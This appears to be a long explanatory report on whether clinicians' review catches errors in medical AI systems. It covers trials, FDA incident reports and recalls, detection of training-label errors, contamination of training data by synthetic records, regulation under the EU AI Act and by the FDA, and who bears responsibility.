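The raw and adjusted results can favor different groups because their patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the patients in the group with the tool but 9% of those in the other group. If treatment failed more often at Zimmerman regardless of the clinician, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is.

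During the trial, 33 serious adverse events occurred, including 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths. Independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. But the trial was far too small to rule out rare harms. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

These results are compatible with harmful advice in 7.8% of consultations. In the earlier study, harmful advice reached the final notes in about 46 of every 1,000 consultations, and the tool reduced an existing risk in about 80. Suppose that one in 50 of the harmful cases led to a treatment failure, and that one in 50 of the helpful cases prevented one:

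added failures = 46 × 0.02 = 0.9 per 1,000 patients

prevented failures = 80 × 0.02 = 1.6 per 1,000 patients

The net effect would be 0.7 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The "one in 50" figure is invented, but the result shows how small the effect could be when most minor illnesses get better anyway. The trial's estimate ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, so it was too imprecise to distinguish this effect from none. The tool could have harmed some patients even if it helped a larger number.

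Clinicians in the comparison group, who work without the tool, also make mistakes. In the earlier study, reviewers had safety concerns about 37% of the notes that clinicians wrote before they consulted the LLM. If the LLM endorses a bad prescription that the clinician would have written anyway, the patient is no worse off than a similar patient in the comparison group, so the trial would show no harm from the tool.

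The tool had also changed between the two studies. In the trial, it ran automatically while clinicians wrote their notes, and its instructions directed it towards Kenyan guidelines. It also gave a red alert when it classified something in the notes as wrong or dangerous. Experts reviewed 1,000 red-alert responses and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe, 40 as neutral, and 42 (4.2%) as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

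The experts judged that clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. At least 634 of those decisions must have concerned safe advice, because only 82 responses were unsafe or neutral. Clinicians therefore probably often failed to follow good advice in full. They followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. These totals don't show how many of the 42 unsafe responses clinicians accepted.

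Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations, however, were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. Better plans did not clearly lead to fewer treatment failures, perhaps because failures were rare in both groups.

Every patient in the trial saw a clinician, and no group received the LLM's advice without one, so the trial doesn't show how many errors clinicians stopped or how much of its reassuring result was due to human review. The researchers mention that training data from richer countries may suit Kenyan clinics poorly, but they did not test this or look for the source of the LLM's errors.

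### Incident reports and recalls

Unlike these studies, which each cover one hospital or group of clinics, incident reports cover a whole country, but they give much less detail about each case. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over six years by manufacturers, health workers and patients. According to Sebin and Sebin, 16% of the reports described harm, 9% disruption to care, and 4% near misses.

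Most of these reports had little to do with what a model had learned. One type of mammography machine accounted for 184 of them, mainly because of mechanical faults such as parts that moved unexpectedly. The most common harm was extra exposure to X-rays, usually because staff had to repeat a failed scan.

The 16% is a share of reports and can't be turned into a rate of harm, because the reports don't include how many times people used the devices. Forty-three harmful events would be alarming in 1,000 uses but might be acceptable in 100 million. Some manufacturers also report more diligently than others. Babic and colleagues found that fewer than five products accounted for over 98% of the adverse events in their set of reports on AI devices, compared with about 85% for other devices. They caution that these products are not necessarily worse than the rest, since their makers may report more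 carefully.

The reports are also weak evidence about causes. Of the reports that Babic and colleagues studied, 73% did not record whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. The only two reports classified as deaths both involved a blood glucose monitor, and the text of both indicated that the death was unrelated to the device.

The standard reporting categories suit broken equipment better than flawed training data. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that would probably cause either if they recurred. A model that learned from its training data to classify small lung collapses as normal is working as trained when it does so. Babic and colleagues argue that problems such as bias against one group, or poor performance on a rare disease, don't fit the usual idea of a malfunction.

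Lyell, one of the researchers behind the analysis of 266 reports, told Macquarie University that concern about biased training data had rested on theory and simulations. The cost-label study is an exception because it examined an algorithm that was already affecting patients' care. Lyell's team also found that problems with how people used a device were more likely to lead to harm than problems with the device itself. But manufacturers submitted 241 of the 266 reports, and they may be quicker to blame users than their own products.

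For anyone trying to judge human review, the most serious gap is that a clinician who notices a wrong result and overrides it usually has nothing to report. Only the 4% of near misses offer a glimpse of these catches, such as staff who spotted an excessive dose of insulin or radiation before giving it. Without them, nobody can work out a miss rate. Suppose that two hospitals each report one in ten of the AI errors that get past their clinicians:

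| | Wrong AI results | Stopped by clinicians | Missed | Reported | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 100 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 50% |
| Hospital B | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 5 | 5% |

Both hospitals send in five reports, even though B's AI makes ten times as many errors and B's clinicians are far better at catching them. The reports also leave out errors that nobody notices, which are probably the ones that clinicians and the AI are most likely to share.

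Recalls have similar limits. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%, typically about 15 months after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled by November 2024, in 182 separate recalls, according to MedTech Dive. The three extra months seem unlikely to explain the whole difference, so the two teams may have matched recalls to devices differently.

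The studies also point to different problems. MedTech Dive reports that diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause of recalls in the study by Lee and colleagues. Ren and colleagues instead looked at safety reports and notices about the recalled devices, and found problems with use for 12 devices, software problems for 11 and unexpected output for 10. A device could have several of these problems, and none was necessarily the reason for its recall. "Unexpected output" could include errors caused by bad training labels, a faulty sensor or a blurred image.

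Recalls were more common among devices with no clinical performance study (7.8%) than among those with one (2.6%). Better testing before release may have prevented some recalls, although the two groups of devices could differ in other ways. A recall depends on somebody noticing a fault. The care-management algorithm might never have prompted an incident report or a recall, because it predicted costs accurately and no single score was obviously wrong. Researchers found its bias only when they compared the scores with the health of nearly 50,000 patients.

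## Can people find the errors before a model learns them?

Correcting wrong labels in the training data can change the result for every similar patient, while a doctor who overrides a wrong result helps only one. Suppose 500 patients in a training archive had a small lung collapse, and radiologists left it out of 300 of the reports. As in the earlier example, a film with a true probability of 0.65 then scores only 0.26, and the model reports "normal". If reviewers restore 185 of the 300 missing labels, the score rises just above 0.5 and the model flags every such film.

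The checkers in this example found only 62% of the wrong labels. If doctors caught the same share of the model's errors at the bedside, they would miss 38%, and they would have to stay just as careful for as long as the hospital used the model.

But the checkers may miss the same collapses that the radiologists missed when they wrote the reports. If the checkers find only 40% of the collapses missing from the reports, they restore 120 labels, the score reaches 0.42, and the model still outputs "normal".

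### How label checking works

Label checking usually starts with several experts labelling the same case independently. Where they disagree, a majority vote can settle the label, or a more senior expert can review the case, ideally with a later scan or other new evidence. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (2026), which covers six sets of images that several people had outlined, also uses STAPLE, a statistical method that gives more weight to people whose outlines seem more reliable. Few developers can afford to have several experts label a whole archive, so software often ranks the existing labels by how likely they are to be wrong, and people re-examine the highest-ranked ones.

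The rule for combining checkers' answers can determine whether the check works. Suppose two checkers each find 40% of the missing collapses, independently of each other. If either one can change a label alone, they restore 64% of the missing labels and the model's score rises to 0.51. If both must agree, they restore only 16% and the score is 0.32. *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (2023) used the stricter rule and counted an image as a problem only if every expert flagged it. This protects correct labels from hasty changes but leaves more wrong ones in place.

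### Software that looks for wrong labels

Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, tested a Bayesian detector called ALED. It begins with a model already trained on the flawed labels. Just before such a model gives its answer, it has reduced each image to a list of numbers, and images of the same kind tend to have similar lists. ALED estimates which numbers are typical of each label, then computes

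likelihood ratio = fit with the other label ÷ fit with the recorded label.

If an X-ray labelled "normal" fits the pneumonia images more than twice as well as the normal ones, ALED flags the label.

The researchers planted the errors by flipping 5% of the labels at random. They compared ALED with Confident Learning, a popular older method.

| Images | Wrong labels ALED found | Wrong labels Confident Learning found | Share of ALED's flags that were right |
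|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 90.7% | 28.9% | 96.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 84.7% | 42.3% | 84.1% |
| Eye photographs | 46.9% | 14.2% | 32.2% |
| Breast scans | 7.4% | 0% | 28.6% |

The breast set had only 546 training images, which probably explains the poor result. On the eye photographs, two-thirds of the flags were false alarms, so a person would need to check each flagged photograph before changing its label.

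Cleaning the data also improved the model. In a separate test on the chest X-rays, Chaudhry and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels, removed every image that ALED flagged and retrained the model. The retrained model made 33.8% fewer errors on correctly labelled test images, while cleaning with Confident Learning reduced errors by 6.2%.

The heart ultrasound study by Islam and colleagues tested both detection and repair. Their detector flags images whose effect on the model keeps changing during training, a sign that the outline doesn't fit what the model has learned from the other images. When a quarter of the outlines had random planted errors, it found 86% of the incomplete outlines, 97% of those with shifted edges and all of those that merged two structures. In the test with incomplete outlines, it flagged 9% of the correct ones. At those rates, if only 10% of outlines were incomplete,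 about half of its flags would be false alarms.

The software repaired each flagged outline by replacing it with the average of the model's recent predictions. This worked well on random errors. When a quarter of the outlines were incomplete, repair raised the faulty outlines' overlap with the correct ones from 0.85 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. But the repairs usually improved the final model only slightly, partly because random errors had done it little harm.

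### Why consistent mistakes are harder to find

Detectors like these flag labels that don't fit the rest of the data. If one clear case of a large collapse is labeled "normal" and nearly all similar films are labeled "collapsed lung", the wrong label stands out. But if radiologists usually leave small collapses out of their reports, the wrong labels look typical. Of the films that score 0.26, 74% are labeled "normal". The software may even flag the films on which a radiologist correctly reported a collapse, and removing those automatically would make the model worse.

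Repair has the same weakness, because a model that has learned a mistake will reintroduce it. When Islam and colleagues left the same heart chamber incomplete in 12.5% of the images, repair raised the overlap from 0.68 to 0.94. With 25% of the images affected, the overlap reached only 0.75, and with 50% it stayed at 0.69.

Real label errors are also much harder to find than planted random ones. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) studied 16,577 skin disease photographs labeled from the captions of online atlases. They had 933 people with medical knowledge judge whether the labels and images were sound, combined the answers using a model that estimated each person's expertise, and had specialists check a sample. About 32% of the labels were wrong by this standard.

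Confident Learning ranked these labels no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.48. The best tool, SelfClean, reached 0.58, and only 0.61 on everyday photographs with real labelling mistakes. Some of the apparent failures may be errors in the reference standard, since the human judges agreed less about wrong labels than about duplicate or irrelevant images, and a photograph alone often isn't enough for a diagnosis. Even so, the tools' results on randomly flipped labels are a poor guide to how well they would work on a hospital's archive.

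Someone who suspects a pattern of errors can look for it. For example, a developer could take 20 patients whose CT scans showed a small collapse and check how the archive labelled their X-rays from the same day. If radiologists leave out 60% of small collapses, about 12 of the 20 X-rays would be labelled "normal". This check needs only a few cases and no software, but someone has to think of looking for the pattern, and the patients must have had a CT scan.

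### When AI writes the next model's training data

Hospitals are adding AI-written text to the records that future models will learn from. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) cites one US health system that used AI scribes for more than 2.5 million patient encounters in a year. AI scribes turn a recorded consultation into a draft note. If the clinician misses an error in the draft, the error becomes part of the record and may become a training label.

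Suppose a hospital's radiologists leave out only 20% of small collapses when they write their own reports. A model trained on those reports would score our film at 0.8 × 0.65, or 0.52, and flag it. Instead the hospital buys a model that drafts every report and always calls small collapses normal. Its radiologists review the drafts and, swayed by the word "normal", miss 40% of the collapses. The only small collapses now in the record are the ones they added, so

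next model's score = (1 − miss rate) × true probability = 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39.

A model trained on the new records outputs "normal". The hospital has copied another hospital's error into its own data, even though its radiologists corrected most of the drafts.

An error in a note can also mislead an AI without retraining, because LLMs read existing notes when they answer questions about a patient. HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI’s 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026) describes tests of 20 LLMs in which errors in realistic discharge notes misled the models more easily than errors in social media posts did.

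### Four generations of synthetic records

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested an extreme version of this loop. They trained a model on real records, had it write new ones, trained a second model only on those, and continued for four rounds. Every model started from the same original settings, so any decline came from the training text, not from repeated retraining.

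One experiment used 216,307 radiology reports and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with each new model learning from the previous model's reports. By the fourth round, the number of different words in the reports had fallen from 12,078 to about 200. Lung masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample the researchers analysed. We would expect this if each model slightly under-reports rare findings, since the next model then has even fewer examples to learn from.

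In another experiment, the models wrote reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays. Each model saw the real images but learned from the reports of the model before it. The rate of false reassurance, meaning "no acute findings" in a report on an X-ray with a serious abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Detection of fluid around the lung fell from 83% to almost zero. The results for collapsed lungs contradict each other. In one analysis, detection fell from 82% to 30%, but in another, the model reported a collapse in 95% of all images.

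These errors came from the training data, but the main experiments trained only on synthetic text. Real records also contain human-written notes and drafts that clinicians have corrected, so any decline would probably be slower. He and colleagues acknowledge this, and their tests of three remedies show how much difference real text makes. They trained GPT-2 on 5,000 reports in each round and measured its perplexity on real reports (lower perplexity means the model predicts the wording better). The first model, trained only on real reports, had a perplexity of about 5.4.

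| Training reports in each round | Perplexity on real reports after four rounds |
|---|---|
| All synthetic | 211.5 |
| All synthetic, rising to 25,000 reports | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |

Adding more synthetic text made the results worse, but replacing a quarter of it with real reports prevented most of the decline. The filter kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and favoured unusual real reports. Filtering barely changed the perplexity but raised the number of different words in the model's reports from 43 to 93, which is still very few.

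He and colleagues judged these remedies by wording and image quality, not by whether they reduced false reassurance. Such a filter might do little to catch reports that miss small collapses, because a report that wrongly calls a film normal looks just like thousands of correct ones.

Two physicians also edited 100 AI-written discharge summaries until each was clinically acceptable. The summaries covered 25 patients, with one version from each of four model generations, and the physicians didn't know which generation each came from. They changed 56.8% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, 65.4% from the next generation, and an average of 87.6% from the last two.

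He and colleagues argue that this evaluation undermines the assumption that human review will filter out bad text, but it doesn't test that assumption. The physicians had instructions to correct every summary, and they rewrote most of the worst ones, so they evidently noticed that something was wrong. The researchers didn't count the errors the physicians missed or train a model on the corrected summaries. Their experiments show what can happen without human verification, but they don't measure how much of the damage verification would prevent.

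### How well clinicians correct AI drafts

The most direct evidence on AI-drafted messages is an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), which PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, four of which contained planted errors. According to Epocrates, 65% to 75% of the physicians failed to correct the errors adequately. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one faulty reply. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

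Physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts without editing them. That is well below the miss rate, so some physicians edited a faulty draft and still left the error in. A hospital that counted every edited draft as properly checked would overestimate how well its review worked.

In routine use, clinicians discard most AI-drafted messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes hospital pilots in which clinicians used 12% to 20% of the drafts at first, though this later rose to 36% in one pilot. Discarding a draft stops its errors but also loses anything useful in it. If drafts improve and clinicians use more of them, more of the remaining errors could get through.

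Results for clinical notes are mixed. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, whereas an LLM's mistakes usually read well. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-written summaries for 100 hospital admissions at NYU Langone Health. Trainee doctors edited a smaller share of the AI's text than of physicians' text, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI-drafted summaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. Neither paper traces the errors to training data.

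Published studies of AI scribes mostly measure time saved and burnout. Raka and colleagues conclude that this evidence doesn't show whether clinicians catch the scribes' errors, and that no study has measured this in trainees.

Omissions are the most common error in AI-written notes. O'Kane and colleagues found that 3.45% of the sentences in a consultation were left out of the note and 1.47% of the sentences in a note were invented. 16.7% of the omissions and 44% of the inventions were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a Dutch comparison of 292 pairs of summaries, blinded clinicians rated the AI's versions as less complete than the physicians' but about equally correct.

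A reviewer can notice that a note leaves out an allergy only by remembering that the patient mentioned it or by checking the recording or the chart. Checking takes time, which the tool is usually meant to save. Noticing the omission is also harder for a doctor who never met the patient, such as one signing a summary of a long hospital stay.

### What overrides can reveal

If a hospital records every time a clinician rejects the AI's answer, the log may reveal a fault that no single case would. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and reviewers reject half of the wrong ones and 4% of the correct ones. Suppose all 50 errors are among 100 films that show signs of a small collapse.

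| Films | Number | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of a small collapse | 100 | 25 | 2 | 27% |
| All others | 900 | 0 | 36 | 4% |

Of the 63 overrides, 25 (40%) corrected an AI error. A single override is therefore weak evidence that the AI was wrong, but the difference between 27% and 4% is a strong sign that something is wrong with one kind of case. The hospital could check a sample of those films against CT scans, including some where the doctor accepted the result. If the model was wrong, the developer could check the labels on similar films in the training data. The cause might still be something else, such as a new X-ray machine.

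Edits to AI-written notes show how much overrides can depend on the reviewer. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* has editing data for 960 notes from one pilot. Physicians left 14.9% of them untouched and typically changed 9% of the words, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The AI probably wasn't that much worse for some doctors than for others. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, a study of 200 encounters, found that clinicians often corrected facts, but also added details expected in their specialty, changed how certain a diagnosis sounded and shortened the text. A developer who treated every edit as a correction would train the next model partly on personal style.

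The log is least useful for errors that the reviewers also make. If they caught only 2 of the 50 wrong results, they would reject 4 of the 100 films with signs of a small collapse, the same 4% as for other films. To find that fault, the hospital would have to check some of the results that nobody questioned.

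## Who is responsible for making human review work?

An emergency doctor can't correct an AI system's training data or decide how many patients to see in an hour. Developers control the data, and hospitals control workloads and staff training, so the quality of human review depends heavily on what both do beforehand. Laws and official guidance give developers and hospitals some duties but leave large gaps.

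### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* that these include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment under EU device law, which means most devices above the lowest risk class. Three articles of the Act matter most for human review.

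Article 10 requires developers to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also look for biases that could affect people's health, and correct them. The Act sets no maximum share of wrong labels, but a developer that took labels from old X-ray reports and never checked any against the X-rays themselves would struggle to show that it had met these requirements.

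Finding a bias against one group often requires sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets hospitals as well as developers use such data for this purpose under strict conditions. A hospital could therefore check whether a model underestimates risk in a group whose illnesses clinicians often miss, but the amendment doesn't require it to.

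Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, staying aware of automation bias and being able to override the output. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, point out that Article 14 gives no detailed guidance on how to achieve this in practice.

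Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers organisations that use a system, such as hospitals. They must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Support arguably includes enough time, but the article doesn't limit how many results one person may check in an hour. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the hospital guide *The EU AI Act*. The guide cites a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

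Oversight under Article 14 doesn't necessarily mean a clinician checks every result. Shojaei and colleagues apply the law to an example system that sorts prostate scans. If the system classifies a scan with high confidence as showing no significant cancer, that result becomes the final diagnosis, and radiologists read only the other scans. If incorrect training labels had led the system to classify one kind of tumour as normal, no radiologist would see those scans in time to reject the result.

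### When the EU duties start

Under the July amendment, the high-risk duties don't apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, so guides that give August 2026 are out of date. Hospitals and developers must already support staff in learning about AI, but the amended duty doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

Products on the market before August 2028 will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies, so a developer can keep selling an unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

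A chest X-ray model trained on incomplete reports and launched in 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting Article 10, although EU device law would still apply to it. The exemption might discourage the developer from fixing the model, because retraining it on corrected labels would trigger all the high-risk duties if that counts as a significant design change.

Developers' duties under the AI Act may also narrow. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already protects people at least as well as the Act, so that it can limit the overlapping duties. It can limit developers' duties under Articles 10 and 14, but not hospitals' duties under Article 26, and only if overall protection does not fall.

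In May 2026, EU negotiators rejected a proposal to exempt medical devices from most of the Act, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. But a separate revision of device law could make the device rules the main framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The European Parliament plans to vote on that revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

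### US and WHO guidance

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review software can determine whether the FDA regulates it. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and the FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains how the agency interprets that exclusion.

To avoid being classed as a device, the software must meet four conditions. First, it must not analyse medical images or certain signals, so a chest X-ray model is still a device. Second, it must display or analyse medical information. Third, it must support the decisions of a health professional, not a patient. Fourth, it must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

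The FDA recommends meeting the last condition by describing the intended patients, the required inputs and how the developer built and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and anything important that is unknown, according to an article in the National Law Review. Another article there notes that the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. A doctor with two minutes to choose a drug may not have time to review the basis of a recommendation.

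Software that meets all four conditions is not regulated as a medical device, so the clinician's review partly replaces the regulator's. Yet the information the FDA recommends providing may not help a clinician find an error in the training data. For example, the description "trained on 200,000 patient records and validated on 20,000 more" could be accurate even if the model learned to treat untested patients as healthy.

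The World Health Organization's (WHO) non-binding 2021 guidance on AI ethics calls for people to remain in control of medical decisions. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) reports that the WHO, the FDA and the EU all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them.

None of these provisions explicitly requires proof that reviewers catch errors. Article 14 comes closest, because a regulator could ask for evidence that oversight is effective, but it sets no maximum miss rate and doesn't require testing reviewers with incorrect AI advice. The FDA's condition concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, so a developer could meet it without measuring how many errors they catch.

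### The case against relying on clinicians

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *The BMJ* that relying on human review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention, and they often can't see how a model reached its answer. Toro-Tobon and colleagues call it a fragile assumption that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably detect a complex system's errors. The experiments support their argument, since clinicians often accepted wrong advice even with more time than a busy ward allows.

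The case against making doctors the main safeguard is particularly strong for errors that come from training data, because doctors have the least information about them. A developer can compare a sample of training labels with patients' later scans, but a doctor sees one result at a time and usually has no access to the training data.

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, adds that a trained clinician may not be available to review the AI's output. One promise of medical AI is to bring care to places without specialists. Price told Michigan Law that a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work loses its value if an ophthalmologist has to double-check every answer.

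Suppose 10,000 people need an eye check, 500 of them have a treatable disease, and the only ophthalmologist can review 2,000 cases a year. If the ophthalmologist must review every AI result, only 2,000 people can get a check that year, and about 400 of the 500 with the disease will go unchecked.

Now suppose the AI screens everyone, and the ophthalmologist reviews only the people it flags. With a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, the AI flags 425 people with the disease and 950 without it, and the ophthalmologist has time to review them all. This finds far more disease than reviewing every result would. But the AI misses 75 people with the disease, and no clinician looks at their images. If the training labels left out one form of the disease, the people who have it will probably be among those 75.

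The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* reports that Price therefore wants developers to test how well AI performs with minimal oversight, and experts to check random samples of its results after release. Random checks would include results that no clinician had questioned. In the eye example, 500 people sampled from the 8,625 the AI cleared would include about four missed cases, enough to suggest a problem if the experts could recognise the disease.

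There are still good reasons to keep clinicians involved. They often have information that the model lacks. The emergency doctor can see that the man with the collapsed lung is struggling to breathe, while the model's only input is the film. Giorgetti and colleagues add that clinicians can consider patients' preferences and values, which AI systems often leave out. Clinicians can also stop gross errors, as the intensive care doctors did when they rejected most of the extreme doses.

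These strengths justify giving clinicians the power to reject a result, but they don't make review a dependable check on less obvious errors, such as a risk score that is slightly too low. Some reviewers also lack the advantage of knowing the patient. A radiologist reading films in another building, for example, usually hasn't met them.

### Blame for following or rejecting the AI

Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a doctor who examines a thyroid lump by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. The doctor could be blamed whether they follow the tool or overrule it.

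| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows the AI | The patient gets the right care | The patient has unnecessary and possibly harmful care, and the doctor may be blamed for not questioning the AI |
| Doctor rejects the AI | Cancer treatment is delayed, and the doctor may be liable | The patient avoids unnecessary care, but the doctor has to document and justify the decision |

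Fear of blame can lead a doctor to follow AI advice that they have correctly doubted. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a missed cancer is 10 times as bad for the patient as an unnecessary biopsy. A biopsy is then worthwhile if the chance of cancer is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. If the doctor fears blame for a missed cancer 20 times as much as blame for an unnecessary biopsy, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. A doctor who puts the chance at 7% would then follow an AI's recommendation to order a biopsy, even after recognising that it isn't in the patient's interest.

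Malpractice law usually asks whether a doctor met the accepted standard of care. Giorgetti and colleagues report that legal scholars disagree about whether a doctor is liable for relying on AI advice that proves wrong, and that it is unclear how to divide liability among doctors, hospitals and developers. The AI Act doesn't settle this, because it regulates safety, not compensation. But by assigning oversight to people, it may increase their share of the responsibility when something goes wrong.

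Giorgetti and colleagues warn that doctors could become a "liability sponge", Elish and Hwang's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine's mistakes. They imagine a clinic that buys an accurate AI system, asks its doctors only to check the output, and gives them more patients because checking is quicker than a full assessment. The doctors no longer have time to think critically about each case, so they start to accept whatever the AI suggests. If a patient is harmed, a doctor may bear too much of the blame for a workflow that the clinic designed, or for a fault in the developer's product.

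This is a legal argument, not a study of court decisions, so it doesn't show how often doctors are blamed unfairly. Several parties can share liability for the same injury, so a court could hold the hospital or developer partly responsible. Giorgetti and colleagues recommend giving doctors training and enough time to evaluate the AI's output, which would also make it fairer to hold a doctor responsible for a careless review.

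### Remove the hazard before warning the user

Safety engineers first try to remove a hazard by changing the design. They then add protective measures, such as guards or alarms, against any remaining danger. Warnings and training come last because they work only if people stay alert and respond correctly. EU device law puts risk controls in this order, and Article 9 of the AI Act contains a similar sequence.

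For a model that misses small lung collapses, the order would be:

1. Correct the labels and retrain the model. If the label itself is a poor proxy, choose a better one.
2. Stop the system from reporting "normal" for the kinds of film it misreads, and send those films to a radiologist without an AI result.
3. Tell clinicians about the remaining weakness and train them to look for it.

Ordinary human review is closest to the last step because it depends on clinicians staying vigilant. The care-management algorithm is an example of why the order matters. Changing its label would have corrected far more of the racial bias than the doctors' decisions did.

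The AI Act requires developers to remove or reduce risks through design only as far as is technically feasible, and they can't correct errors they haven't found. Human review may be one of the few safeguards against the errors that remain, but developers shouldn't treat it as a reason not to look for errors themselves.

### Five proposed control points

Sebin and Sebin propose checks at five points between the training data and harm to a patient, and suggest who should be responsible for each.

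| Control point | What to monitor | Who is responsible | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and prediction target | Missing data, disagreement over labels, underrepresented groups | Developer or data steward, and a clinical owner | Delay use, correct the data and test again |
| AI behaviour | Local accuracy, errors by patient group, how often the system withholds an answer | Developer and hospital | Restrict or suspend use, or restore an earlier version |
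| Clinicians' use of the AI | How often they follow wrong advice, overrides, checking time, number of alerts | Workflow owner, human-factors specialists and clinical leaders | Redesign the workflow, adjust alerts and test again |
| Effects on care | Referrals, treatment, waiting times, workload, unequal access | Clinical service, operations staff, and quality and safety staff | Change the alert threshold, add staff or narrow the AI's use |
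| Harm to patients | Harm and near misses per use, severity, repeated events | Safety or AI governance team, system owner and developer | Contain the problem, report it, correct it or withdraw the system |

The third control point would fill the main gap in the official rules. Sebin and Sebin want hospitals to test how clinicians respond to incorrect advice before using a system, and to keep monitoring them afterwards. They also argue that clinicians need usable information about the AI's uncertainty, authority to override it and enough time to check it.

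The last control point would make incident reports more informative. Each report would record the software version, the AI's output, what the clinician did and, where possible, how many times people had used the system. A hospital could use that count to calculate a rate of harm, which it can't do with current reports.

The five checks may not be independent. If the hospital's own records also leave out small collapses, the labels may appear sound at the first check and the model may appear accurate at the second. Clinicians used to those records may then accept the model's results at the third. At least one check would need better evidence, such as CT scans.

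Sebin and Sebin present these controls as proposals to test. Nobody has yet validated the full set prospectively. It contains no universal limits for errors or delays, so each hospital would set its own in advance and could set them too loosely. Sebin and Sebin also cite a 2026 review of 77 governance frameworks, many of which had limited real-world applicability.

Staffing may be the hardest part. Price warns that many smaller or poorly funded hospitals lack the expertise and support staff to test AI locally, so they rely on their clinicians instead. In such a hospital, one overworked doctor could be the clinical owner, the workflow owner and the reviewer.
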